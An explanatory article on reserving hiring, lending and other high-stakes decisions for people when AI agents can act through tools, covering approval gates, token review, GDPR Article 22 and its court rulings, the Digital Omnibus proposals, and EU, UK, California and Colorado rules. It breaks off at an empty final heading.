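# Reserving hiring, credit and other high-stakes decisions for humans in AI agent systems

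## What it means to reserve a decision for a person

Reserving a decision for a person means making a rule that software may not decide it. Some employers, lenders and public bodies adopt such rules for themselves, and some legislatures impose them, mostly for decisions that affect someone's prospects, such as who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. European data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since a 1995 directive, and the restriction is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Lazcoz and de Hert recount in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (2022). For most of that time, a program produced a score, and a clerk or another program acted on it. Language models can now operate other software, so a single system can read an application, reject it, write the letter and update the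 record.

### An agent with 400 applications

An employer with 20 interview places receives 400 applications for one post. The AI agent handling them can read the CVs, write to candidates and change their status in the employer's database from "received" to "interview" or "rejected". Once the 20 places are full, the other 380 applicants have lost their chance, and one of them may ask who turned them down.

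The same question applies to a lender's agent that collects payslips and bank statements, asks applicants for whatever is missing, and can set a loan application to "declined".

An *agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems, with one or more models inside, that act within an environment. The other software matters because a language model on its own only produces text. To reject candidate 212, the model produces a structured request, called a *tool call*, that names the database tool, the candidate and the new status. Ordinary software then carries out the request. Until it does, the candidate's status has not changed, and other software can still block or hold the request.

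The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, here the employer or the lender. It is seldom the company that trained the model. The deployer chooses the agent's tools and usually writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task ("Never reject a candidate yourself"). According to *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), many agents let the deployer set which actions the agent may take and when it must ask permission. For instance, the deployer could allow purchases up to a certain sum and require permission above it. The deployer remains responsible for what the agent does.

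Feng and colleagues separate two properties that a deployer can adjust. *Agency* is the capacity to act, which grows with the tools available, and *autonomy* is the extent to which the agent runs without a user's involvement. The employer could lower agency by taking the status tool away, or leave the tool in place and lower autonomy by making every rejection wait for a manager. It could do either with a very capable model. A reserved decision therefore need not end once models read CVs well enough, because the employer may have reasons for keeping rejections with a person that have little to do with the model's accuracy.

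### Preparing, recommending and taking a decision

The agent *prepares* a decision when it gathers what the manager needs, for example by extracting the years of experience from each CV, noting a missing certificate, or writing to a candidate to ask for it. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents in the compliance review of small-business loan applications, and the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) that they cut eight to ten hours of work to under one. These agents are preparing the decision as long as a person then grants or refuses the loan.

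The agent *recommends* when its output indicates an outcome, whether with a word ("reject"), a score or a red light. It often prepares and recommends in the same document. Banks now let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). In a loan memo, the agent prepares the decision when it sets out the borrower's accounts and recommends one if it advises refusal in the last paragraph.

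The agent *takes* the decision when the outcome takes effect without anyone weighing the case. In the example, the status field changes and the rejection letter goes out. The agent has still taken the decision if a person only delivers the news. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 study of people who work with AI systems, included, for example, finance staff who told customers about approvals and denials that their underwriting software had generated.

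The ICO counts more than the final job offer as a decision. Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, covers shortlisting a candidate, recommending one for interview, rejecting one and promoting one. Many employers would truthfully say that a person makes the final offer, but by the ICO's standard their agent is close to a reserved decision as soon as it starts work, because choosing 20 interviewees from 400 applicants is already a decision about all 400.

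Employers often open with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and filter out everyone who answers no. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, from its 2026 report on automated hiring, the result is not a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. That reasoning fits a tick-box form much better than it fits an agent. An agent that reads a CV, sees a foreign degree and no mention of a visa, and concludes that the applicant has no right to work in the UK has evaluated the CV and may be wrong.

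An agent that prepares information for a decision can influence the outcome even if it gives no advice. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses algorithms that pick out facts for a decision-maker instead of recommending an action. In its mathematical model, a sophisticated reader draws conclusions from what a summary leaves out, while a naive reader does not. Highlighting designed for the sophisticated reader can perform arbitrarily badly for the naive one. A manager who sees three lines on each of 400 candidates depends heavily on how the agent chose those lines, and a ranked list can do even more to determine the manager's decision.

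### Three arrangements

Engineers have long graded the division of work between people and machines. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. These scales measure how much a person does. For the narrower matter of who decides, a legal distinction is more helpful. Lazcoz and de Hert separate decisions in which a person is an essential component from decisions in which a person steps in only on request. If one also asks whether the agent proposes an outcome before the person considers the case, there are three arrangements, from strictest to loosest:

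1. A person decides and the agent only prepares.
2. The agent proposes and a person approves.
3. The agent decides and a person reviews on request.

The employer has fully reserved the decision when the agent only prepares for it. The manager works from the CVs and the agent's notes, chooses 20 people, and changes the candidates' statuses. Thomas Ioele, who runs the staffing company TalentBridge, wants something close to this. Mills (2026), in *When AI should—and shouldn’t—handle hiring*, reports his view that AI can help screen and organise candidates while recruiters judge motivation, fit and long-term potential. But "screen" can mean sorting the files or discarding most of them. The ICO illustrates the difference with a company that gives software developers a multiple-choice test marked by a computer. Software has taken the decision if the company rejects half the candidates on those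 scores alone, but not if it weighs the scores together with an interview and a group exercise that people have scored.

Under approval, the agent draws up the list of 380 rejections and the software holds them at an *approval gate*, a point where an action waits until a person approves or refuses it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, describes such a pause before consequential actions as a common pattern in working systems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works.

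The request for audits makes sense because the gate guarantees only that somebody clicked. An approval reserves a decision for a person when the person approving it actually makes the decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires that the person be able to exercise real influence before the outcome applies, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Lawyers call this *meaningful human involvement*. Under the GDPR, a decision without it is a *solely automated decision*, however many people handled the file.

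The same chapter describes a manager whose screen shows each candidate in red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions. It contrasts them with the decisions of a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, has the CVs and other material to hand, and then decides on each candidate.

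Suppose the agent marks 60 of the 400 candidates green, and the manager reads those 60 files with care, picks 20, and confirms the agent's 340 rejections in a batch. By this standard, the manager has made the decision for 60 candidates and the agent for the other 340, so the employer has reserved the decision for a person in some cases but not in others. Having the manager spend five minutes on each of the 400 applications would take about 33 hours, which is most of the working week that the employer used the agent to save.

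Feng and colleagues have a related concern about approval, and list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem. At their approver level, the user signs off on consequential actions, but they think agents at this level are best suited to making large numbers of lower-stakes choices. For high-stakes work that requires expertise, they prefer the operator level, where the user directs and the agent assists.

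An employer's honest belief that people make its hiring decisions is weak evidence that they do. The *Introduction* to the ICO's hiring report records that the regulator contacted 37 employers in 2025. Most thought it unlikely that their tools made decisions in the legal sense, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions. That proportion can't be applied to employers in general, because participation was voluntary and the ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises deployers to presume that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output without checking it enough.

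Under review on request, the agent rejects 380 people, the employer sends the letters, and a person reconsiders the cases of those who object. Some laws accept this. It can be a decent safeguard, but it doesn't reserve the decision for a person, because the agent's decision stands unless the candidate challenges it. Perhaps five of the 380 will object, and a person will then consider only those five cases. The ICO gives an example with 20,000 applicants and software that is 99.9 percent accurate at removing those who fail the minimum criteria. If every error falls on a suitable candidate, the software wrongly rejects 20 people. Each has the right to challenge the result, but must first learn that software made the decision and what criteria it used.

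### Why hiring and credit

The EDPS's short list of consequential uses of automated decision-making includes recruitment, credit approvals, welfare eligibility and medical diagnosis. Recruitment and credit approvals clearly have high stakes for the individual, but that alone does not explain why they are the usual examples.

A high volume of decisions also makes it harder to keep people involved. The ICO describes a yearly graduate and apprentice scheme with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The job site Indeed has 645 million job seekers and 3.5 million employers, and its security chief, Anthony Moisant, has said that it is difficult to keep people involved throughout, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *How to run a company when the AI agents vastly outnumber the humans*. At the same event, Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero said that an agent can go "pretty far" where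 the right outcome is fixed and testable, but that it becomes really hard to remove the person where the decision involves judgement. Hiring and lending decisions involve judgement, which is a reason to keep people in the process even though the volume makes that difficult.

Hiring and credit decisions are also unusually easy for an agent to carry out. It can refuse an applicant with one tool call that changes a single database field, whereas a decision to operate still needs a surgeon. Wrong refusals are also hard to notice afterwards, because employers and lenders see how the people they accept turn out but learn little about those they turn away. Designers of credit systems have responded with restrictions. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for assessing credit risk with an agent, starts from the position that the agent should not be "an unrestricted decision maker", and that the system around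 it should control its tools, its data and how its output reaches the human reviewer.

### Where the prohibition sits

A rule that only a person may reject a candidate can appear in the law, a contract, the model's instructions, the software around the model, or any combination of these. For example, an employer may have signed a contract that forbids automated rejection and then connected an agent that can change a candidate's status without restriction.

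Any such arrangement raises two separate questions, whether the software stops the agent from deciding and whether the person really decides. An employer can lock the status tool so that no tool call ever rejects anyone, yet have a manager who confirms 380 proposals in one morning. Another employer can leave the tool open and restrain the agent only with a line in the system prompt, but have a manager who reads every file. Tests on the agent and its tools can settle the question about the software, but only evidence about the manager can show whether a person decided.

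## Article 22 of the GDPR and how courts read it

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from relying on automated processing alone for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea beyond courts by giving people a right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept the rule as Article 22 and added explicit references to profiling, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. *Profiling* means using software to evaluate someone from their data, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan or do a job well.

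An employer who takes Article 22 for a human-only rule will find that it covers less than such a rule and permits more.

### What the article covers

Paragraph 1 applies when there is a decision, it rests "solely on automated processing", and it either has legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly" affects them. If any of these conditions is missing, Article 22 does not apply, however much software the organisation used.

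A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual status, such as the cancellation of a contract or the refusal of a social benefit. Rejecting a job applicant or refusing a loan may not qualify, because applicants have no right to the job or, in most cases, to the loan. Article 22 still covers these decisions because it also applies to those that "similarly significantly" affect a person. Recital 71, one of the numbered explanations in the GDPR's preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, though a lender or an employer would struggle to argue that the legislature did not mean to include such decisions.

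The GDPR protects people, not companies. If a bank's AI agent refuses a loan to a limited company, the company therefore has no claim under Article 22, although its owner may have one if the bank also scored the owner.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, issued guidelines on Article 22. They require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", as Rijo reports. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee routinely apply the software's output. The ICO's tests develop the same idea for the UK, which has since replaced its own version of Article 22 with more permissive rules.

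Neither Article 22 nor the guidelines set a minimum review time or a minimum share of proposals that a reviewer must overturn. A manager who spends four minutes on a file and overturns one proposal in fifty may or may not be making the decisions. A regulator would have to look at what information the manager saw and what the manager was free to do.

### When the law allows full automation

Paragraph 2 permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

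The contract exception matters most for hiring and lending. The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so an organisation must show that no less intrusive method would work. Even so, automated shortlisting may be necessary in one example from its guidelines, where a popular business receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and cannot practically identify suitable candidates without first using software to filter out irrelevant applications.

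The employer with 400 applications has a weaker case for automating. A manager could read them all in about 33 hours, which would be expensive but clearly possible. A graduate scheme with 10,000 applicants for 100 roles is much closer to the Working Party's example. The narrow reading therefore protects applicants most in small pools and least in very large ones, where employers have the most reason to automate.

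Consent is of limited use to employers because the GDPR requires that people be able to refuse it without suffering for it, and data protection authorities doubt that job applicants can. A lender has a better case for relying on consent if it offers a manual alternative of equal quality. Another exception lets legislatures authorise automated decisions by law, provided the law contains its own safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.

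If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, paragraph 3 requires it to give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. People can exercise all of these rights after the decision, so an employer who met the contract exception would only need to offer review on request.

Article 22 is weaker than the rule many organisations adopt. A policy that only a manager may reject a candidate applies even if the candidate has agreed to an automated decision or the applicant pool is enormous, whereas Article 22's restriction does not apply in those cases. An employer that wants a human-only rule has to write one or rely on a stricter law that imposes it.

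Paragraph 4 adds a limit on sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories, including health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. A solely automated decision may rest on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and both grounds require suitable safeguards. Necessity for a contract is not enough. An agent that reads free text may process sensitive data even if the application form doesn't ask for it. Candidate 212, for example, may explain a gap in employment by mentioning cancer treatment in the CV. An employer relying on the contract exception would have to make sure that the rejection did not rest on the health information, which is difficult to establish when the model weighs the document as a whole.

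### A prohibition or a right to invoke

The words "right not to be subject" left open whether people must invoke the right before it protects them. The right to object to direct marketing in Article 21, for example, has no effect until someone uses it. If Article 22 worked the same way, the employer could let its agent reject all 380 candidates and owe them nothing until one objected. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the rejections are unlawful as soon as they take effect, unless an exception covers them.

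The weaker reading rests on the word "right" and on the article's place in a chapter about individuals' rights. The Working Party preferred to read the article as a prohibition, and its structure favours that reading. Paragraph 2 allows automation with explicit consent, an exception that would be pointless if organisations could already automate decisions unless people objected.

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view. It described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle that individuals do not have to invoke. This makes a large practical difference, because most of the 380 would not know they had anything to object to.

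### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses records about people to calculate the probability that they will meet their payment obligations, and supplies the results to banks and other businesses. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and the applicant sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

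The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Calculating the score was profiling, and no person took part in it. The court in Wiesbaden had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank, and not the organisation that calculated the score, refused the loan.

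The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, as SCHUFA contended, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which usually would not know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA would know but would not have to explain it. Applicants would therefore lose their protection when two companies divided the work.

The Court did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. A national law can authorise automated scoring. The Court expressed serious doubts that the German provision on scoring was compatible with EU law, but left it to the Wiesbaden court to examine whether the provision was a valid authorisation.

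### From a credit score to an agent's ranking

Suppose the employer's agent scores each of the 400 candidates for likely performance and ranks them, and the manager invites the top 20. This closely resembles SCHUFA, because software has turned personal data into a prediction and a person has then acted on it. If the manager hardly ever invites anyone ranked below 20, the agent settled the outcome for candidate 212 when it produced the list. Under the Court's reasoning, the ranking would be a solely automated decision even though the manager approved it.

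Whether the manager "draws strongly" on the ranking is a question of fact, and the employer can collect the evidence by counting how often the manager departs from the list. The Court set no threshold, and an overall rate of departure would not settle the question. A manager who reads only the top 60 files may replace six of the agent's 20 choices, but a low rank was still enough to exclude the other 340 candidates, which puts them in the same position as the loan applicant with a bad score.

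SCHUFA's credit score described one person, whereas a candidate's rank depends on the other 399 candidates and would change in another pool. This difference probably does not help the employer, because with only 20 places, a candidate's relative position determines whether they get one.

A more serious difference is that SCHUFA involved two organisations. The Court was worried about a gap between an agency that could explain the score and a bank that could not. An employer that runs its own agent is responsible for both the ranking and the rejection, so a candidate knows whom to ask. A court could also reach the same result more simply by finding that the manager's review was a token one. The ruling adds most where an outside company scores candidates for its own purposes and sells the results to several employers. That company could then be taking solely automated decisions about people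 it never deals with, and would need to rely on an exception. If a supplier only runs the software on the employer's instructions, the employer remains responsible for the processing.

It is also unclear how the ruling applies to a manager who reads all 400 files and has full authority to depart from the ranking, but still gives it great weight because it has been accurate before. The Working Party's standard would treat this as meaningful involvement, but under the words "draws strongly", taken alone, the ranking might still be the decision. The Court did not have to choose between these readings, because a low score had led to refusal almost automatically. The more plausible interpretation ties strong reliance to that finding, so that a score becomes the decision when the outcome nearly always follows from it. Otherwise, an employer could fall under Article 22 no matter how thorough its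 review was.

The analogy to SCHUFA weakens further if the agent only summarizes facts for the manager. A note that a candidate has six years of experience and lacks a certificate contains no prediction. The agent's selection of facts may influence the manager as much as a score would, but SCHUFA concerned a probability value, and the Court has not extended the ruling to summaries.

The lending example may involve two decisions. If the lender's agent gets a score from a credit agency and marks the application "declined" because the score is low, the agency's score may be a decision under SCHUFA, and the lender's refusal is still a decision too. Rijo notes that the judgment extended Article 22 to credit agencies.

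### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining the logic

The prohibition in Article 22 helps people only if they can find out what happened to them. Article 15 lets a person ask an organisation whether it has made a solely automated decision about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give such information without a request. The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025.

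A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose this, but the agency resisted, citing trade secrets. The dispute went on for years over whether the little information the agency had supplied was enough.

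According to the Court, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so an exhaustive account of every step is not enough, and neither is a formula or algorithm that most people could not understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. If an organisation considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must submit that part to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. On 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied this guidance and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

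An agent built on a language model makes the duty harder to fulfil. A traditional credit model has a list of factors and weights that its owner can explain in plain words. The employer whose agent ranked candidate 212 in 287th place may have only a prompt, a CV and an output. The model can write reasons on request, but they may not describe how it arrived at the ranking, and the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". The comparison with different data is more promising. The employer could run the agent again with two more years of experience in the CV, or with the missing certificate, and report how the rank changed. It would have to repeat each run several times, because the same model can rank the same CV differently from one run to the next.

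These duties apply to decisions that fall under Article 22. If a manager really made the decision, candidate 212 can still obtain a copy of the personal data the employer holds, but not necessarily an explanation of the agent's logic. An employer therefore has a reason to claim that its managers decide, whether or not they do, and a candidate who wants to challenge this claim starts with little information.

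### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to the EU's digital laws. The *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) aims to make compliance cheaper while keeping the same objectives. It would replace the right in Article 22(1) not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a rule that such a decision is permissible only in the three existing situations. It would also expand the contract exception, so that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

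The new form of paragraph 1 does not by itself change what is permitted, because forbidding something except in three cases is equivalent to allowing it only in those cases. The form could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

The expanded contract exception is the larger change. Under the Commission's wording, the employer with 400 applications would no longer have to explain why a manager could not spend 33 hours reading them. It would only have to show that choosing among applicants was necessary for concluding an employment contract, which is true of nearly every hiring decision. Much the same is true of a lender assessing whether an applicant can repay. A respectable argument for the change is that a person could in principle make almost any decision, so the exception would almost never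 apply if it depended on there being no human alternative, but the Working Party had already avoided that result by considering whether the alternative was practical.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected in February that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. In a March paper, it warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first warning follows fairly directly from the text of the Commission's proposal. The warning about human intervention is a prediction about how organisations would behave, since the proposal keeps the right to it. The prediction is reasonable where few people complain, because an employer that automates every rejection needs a person only to handle complaints.

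The omnibus would also affect Article 22 indirectly. According to Rijo, most people discover automated decisions by using the right of access, and the Commission wants to let organisations refuse or charge for access requests they can show are abusive. EDRi fears that organisations could refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, and a rejected candidate gathering evidence of discrimination might have such a purpose. Turki (2026) reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposal weakens workers' data protection rights.

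The member states' governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, soon moved away from part of the Commission's text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22 in the Council's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. A later draft of 22 June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject" but keeps an explanatory recital on the contract exception. Under that recital, the fact that a person could also take the decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

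The June recital would also require an organisation to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. An employer would have to compare software tools with each other, but not with a manager. The draft therefore returns to the familiar form of the right while accepting much of the substance of the Commission's proposal. It leaves the later safeguards and the limit on sensitive data essentially unchanged.

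On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position, published as document 14756/26. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Its wording on Article 22 may differ from the June draft's, because negotiators kept revising the text into October. For instance, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they added a requirement for the Commission to report on whether GDPR obligations are proportionate for small companies. Summaries of the agreement, such as White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, focus on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies.

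The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, employers and lenders in the EU must still follow the current Article 22, including the narrower reading of when a contract makes an automated decision necessary.

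## Laws that require a human decision and laws that accept a later review

Few statutes go further than Article 22 of the GDPR and require a person to decide. The main examples protect people from losing something they already have, such as a courier's account on a delivery app or a patient's insurance cover. For applicants, legislators have mostly required only notice, reasons and a chance to have a person review the decision.

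### Laws under which a person must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. Software may still flag a courier whose deliveries are late, but a person has to decide whether to suspend the account.

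The directive also requires a platform to employ enough staff to oversee the software, train them and give them authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. A suspended worker is entitled to written reasons and can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive generally does not bind a private company until national law implements it, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may have no claim against the platform.

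Article 10 does not specify what the person must read before suspending someone, or who must prove that a person decided. A platform could have an employee confirm a list of suspensions every morning and argue that a person made each decision. A court would probably require more, given how European regulators treat token review under the GDPR, but it would have to infer that requirement from the article.

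California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. State regulators can inspect the software. Because the statute specifies who must decide and what they must consider, a regulator can ask which doctor made a given denial and whether that doctor opened the patient's record.

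SB 1120's prohibition covers denials, delays and modifications, so software may still help get a claim approved. A lender could adopt the same policy for loans, letting its agent approve them but sending every proposed refusal to a person. This works badly for an employer with 400 applications and 20 interview places, because an agent that fills all 20 places has rejected the other 380 candidates without issuing a rejection for a person to review.

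California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, requires a human to make or confirm decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Like the platform directive, it protects people who already have work, so neither law would help candidate 212, a job applicant.

### Laws that offer a person afterwards

Loan applicants in the EU gained a right to human intervention on 20 November 2026, when the revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) began to apply. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses such an application must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and that they have these rights. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages.

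This right applies much more broadly than Article 22. The applicant need only show that automated processing was involved, so the lender can't avoid the duty by showing that a loan officer then weighed the file carefully. But the right doesn't require a person to review a refusal before it takes effect.

The UK has moved further towards review on request. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the general requirement that a solely automated decision fit one of three exceptions, and kept strict conditions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them make representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. With these safeguards, an employer in London may be able to let its agent reject 380 people without meeting one of the Article 22 exceptions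 that an employer in Paris would still need.

The Act leaves much of the meaning of "meaningful human involvement" to guidance, such as the ICO's draft with its example of candidates rated red, amber and green. An employer that claims its managers make the decisions has to be able to show that they do, because UK data protection law requires organisations to demonstrate compliance.

California's privacy regulator has written similar tests into rules that apply from 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer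 whose manager meets all three conditions is outside the rules and does not have to give candidates the required notices.

Businesses covered by the rules must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for technology used in hiring decisions solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception could cover the employer's agent if it only scores candidates on likely performance. Many smaller employers fall outside the rules because California's privacy law applies only to businesses that have at least roughly $28 million in annual revenue, deal in personal data on a large scale, or make a lot of money from it.

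### Colorado: duties that begin with influence

A business can avoid California's rules by having a manager properly review the system's output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a harder test, which is whether the output affected the result at all. It replaces a 2024 AI act that never took effect, and covers companies of any size for decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services.

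The bill allows an agent to reject people but attaches duties to any such decision that software has "materially influenced". Influence is material if the software's output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or constraining the options. An agent that proposes rejections can meet this definition even if a manager approves each one.

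An agent that only prepares a decision can fall outside the law's scope. The bill excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. The exclusion would cover an agent that extracts years of experience from each CV and lists missing certificates. It would no longer apply if the agent also put a red light beside a candidate's name, because the bill treats scores, rankings, recommendations and inferences differently from summaries. The word "solely" matters because agents often summarise and evaluate in the same document.

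General-purpose chatbots are also excluded, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids such use. A recruiter who pastes 400 CVs into one and asks for the best 20 has probably lost the exclusion, even if the policy forbids this. The chatbot's developer is less exposed, because its disclosure duties arise only if somebody marketed, configured or contracted the product for such decisions.

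### The presumption and the hiring example

Other people cannot easily find out whether a score influenced a manager. A rejected candidate sees only the rejection, and the manager may sincerely report having decided independently. The Colorado attorney general therefore used a power in the bill to write a presumption into the implementing rules.

The office published its first draft on 11 August 2026 with two alternative standards for rebutting the presumption. The law blog Byte Back (2026) judged that they differed mainly in strictness and that employers would find the second easier to meet. The office chose the second. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, explains that the office adopted the rules on 19 November, although some steps remained before they became final.

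Under the adopted text, the law presumes material influence if the software produces something like a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the software's output
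- the time reasonably necessary to carry it out
- the authority and the subject-matter expertise to carry it out
- a decision that was inconsistent with the output

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate, and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut it, but only "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". An employer has no such evidence if its manager simply takes whoever the software ranked first and considers nothing more.

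The example applies easily to the manager who reads only the 60 files that the agent scored highest and confirms the other 340 rejections in a batch. For the 60, the employer has a reasonable case if the manager kept notes, because the manager chose among those candidates by reading their CVs. For candidate 212, who was not among the 60, the manager looked only at the score, so the employer owes that candidate everything the law gives to someone whom a covered tool helped to reject.

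An employer might try to avoid the presumption by hiding the scores, so that the agent removes 340 candidates and the manager sees only 60 unranked files, but that should fail. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* points out that the August draft also presumed influence where an output screened what the decision-maker saw. Even without a presumption, an agent that removes 340 candidates has constrained the decision, which the bill lists as a form of material influence.

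If the rebuttal succeeds, the tool is not covered for that decision and the employer owes the candidate no disclosure or review under this law. If it fails, the employer owes both, but it has not necessarily done anything wrong by letting the agent decide. An employer that provides both can automate as much as it likes. Staney adds that the presumption has no bearing on whether anyone discriminated.

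An employer that wants to rely on its managers needs records from the time of the decision, and few recruiters have kept any. In 20 years in the industry, Staney cannot recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, only how fast. The bill requires deployers to keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance. The simplest useful record might be a log of which files the manager opened and for how long, with a sentence of reasons, though the log wouldn't show how carefully the manager had considered the files.

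### What a rejected candidate can ask for

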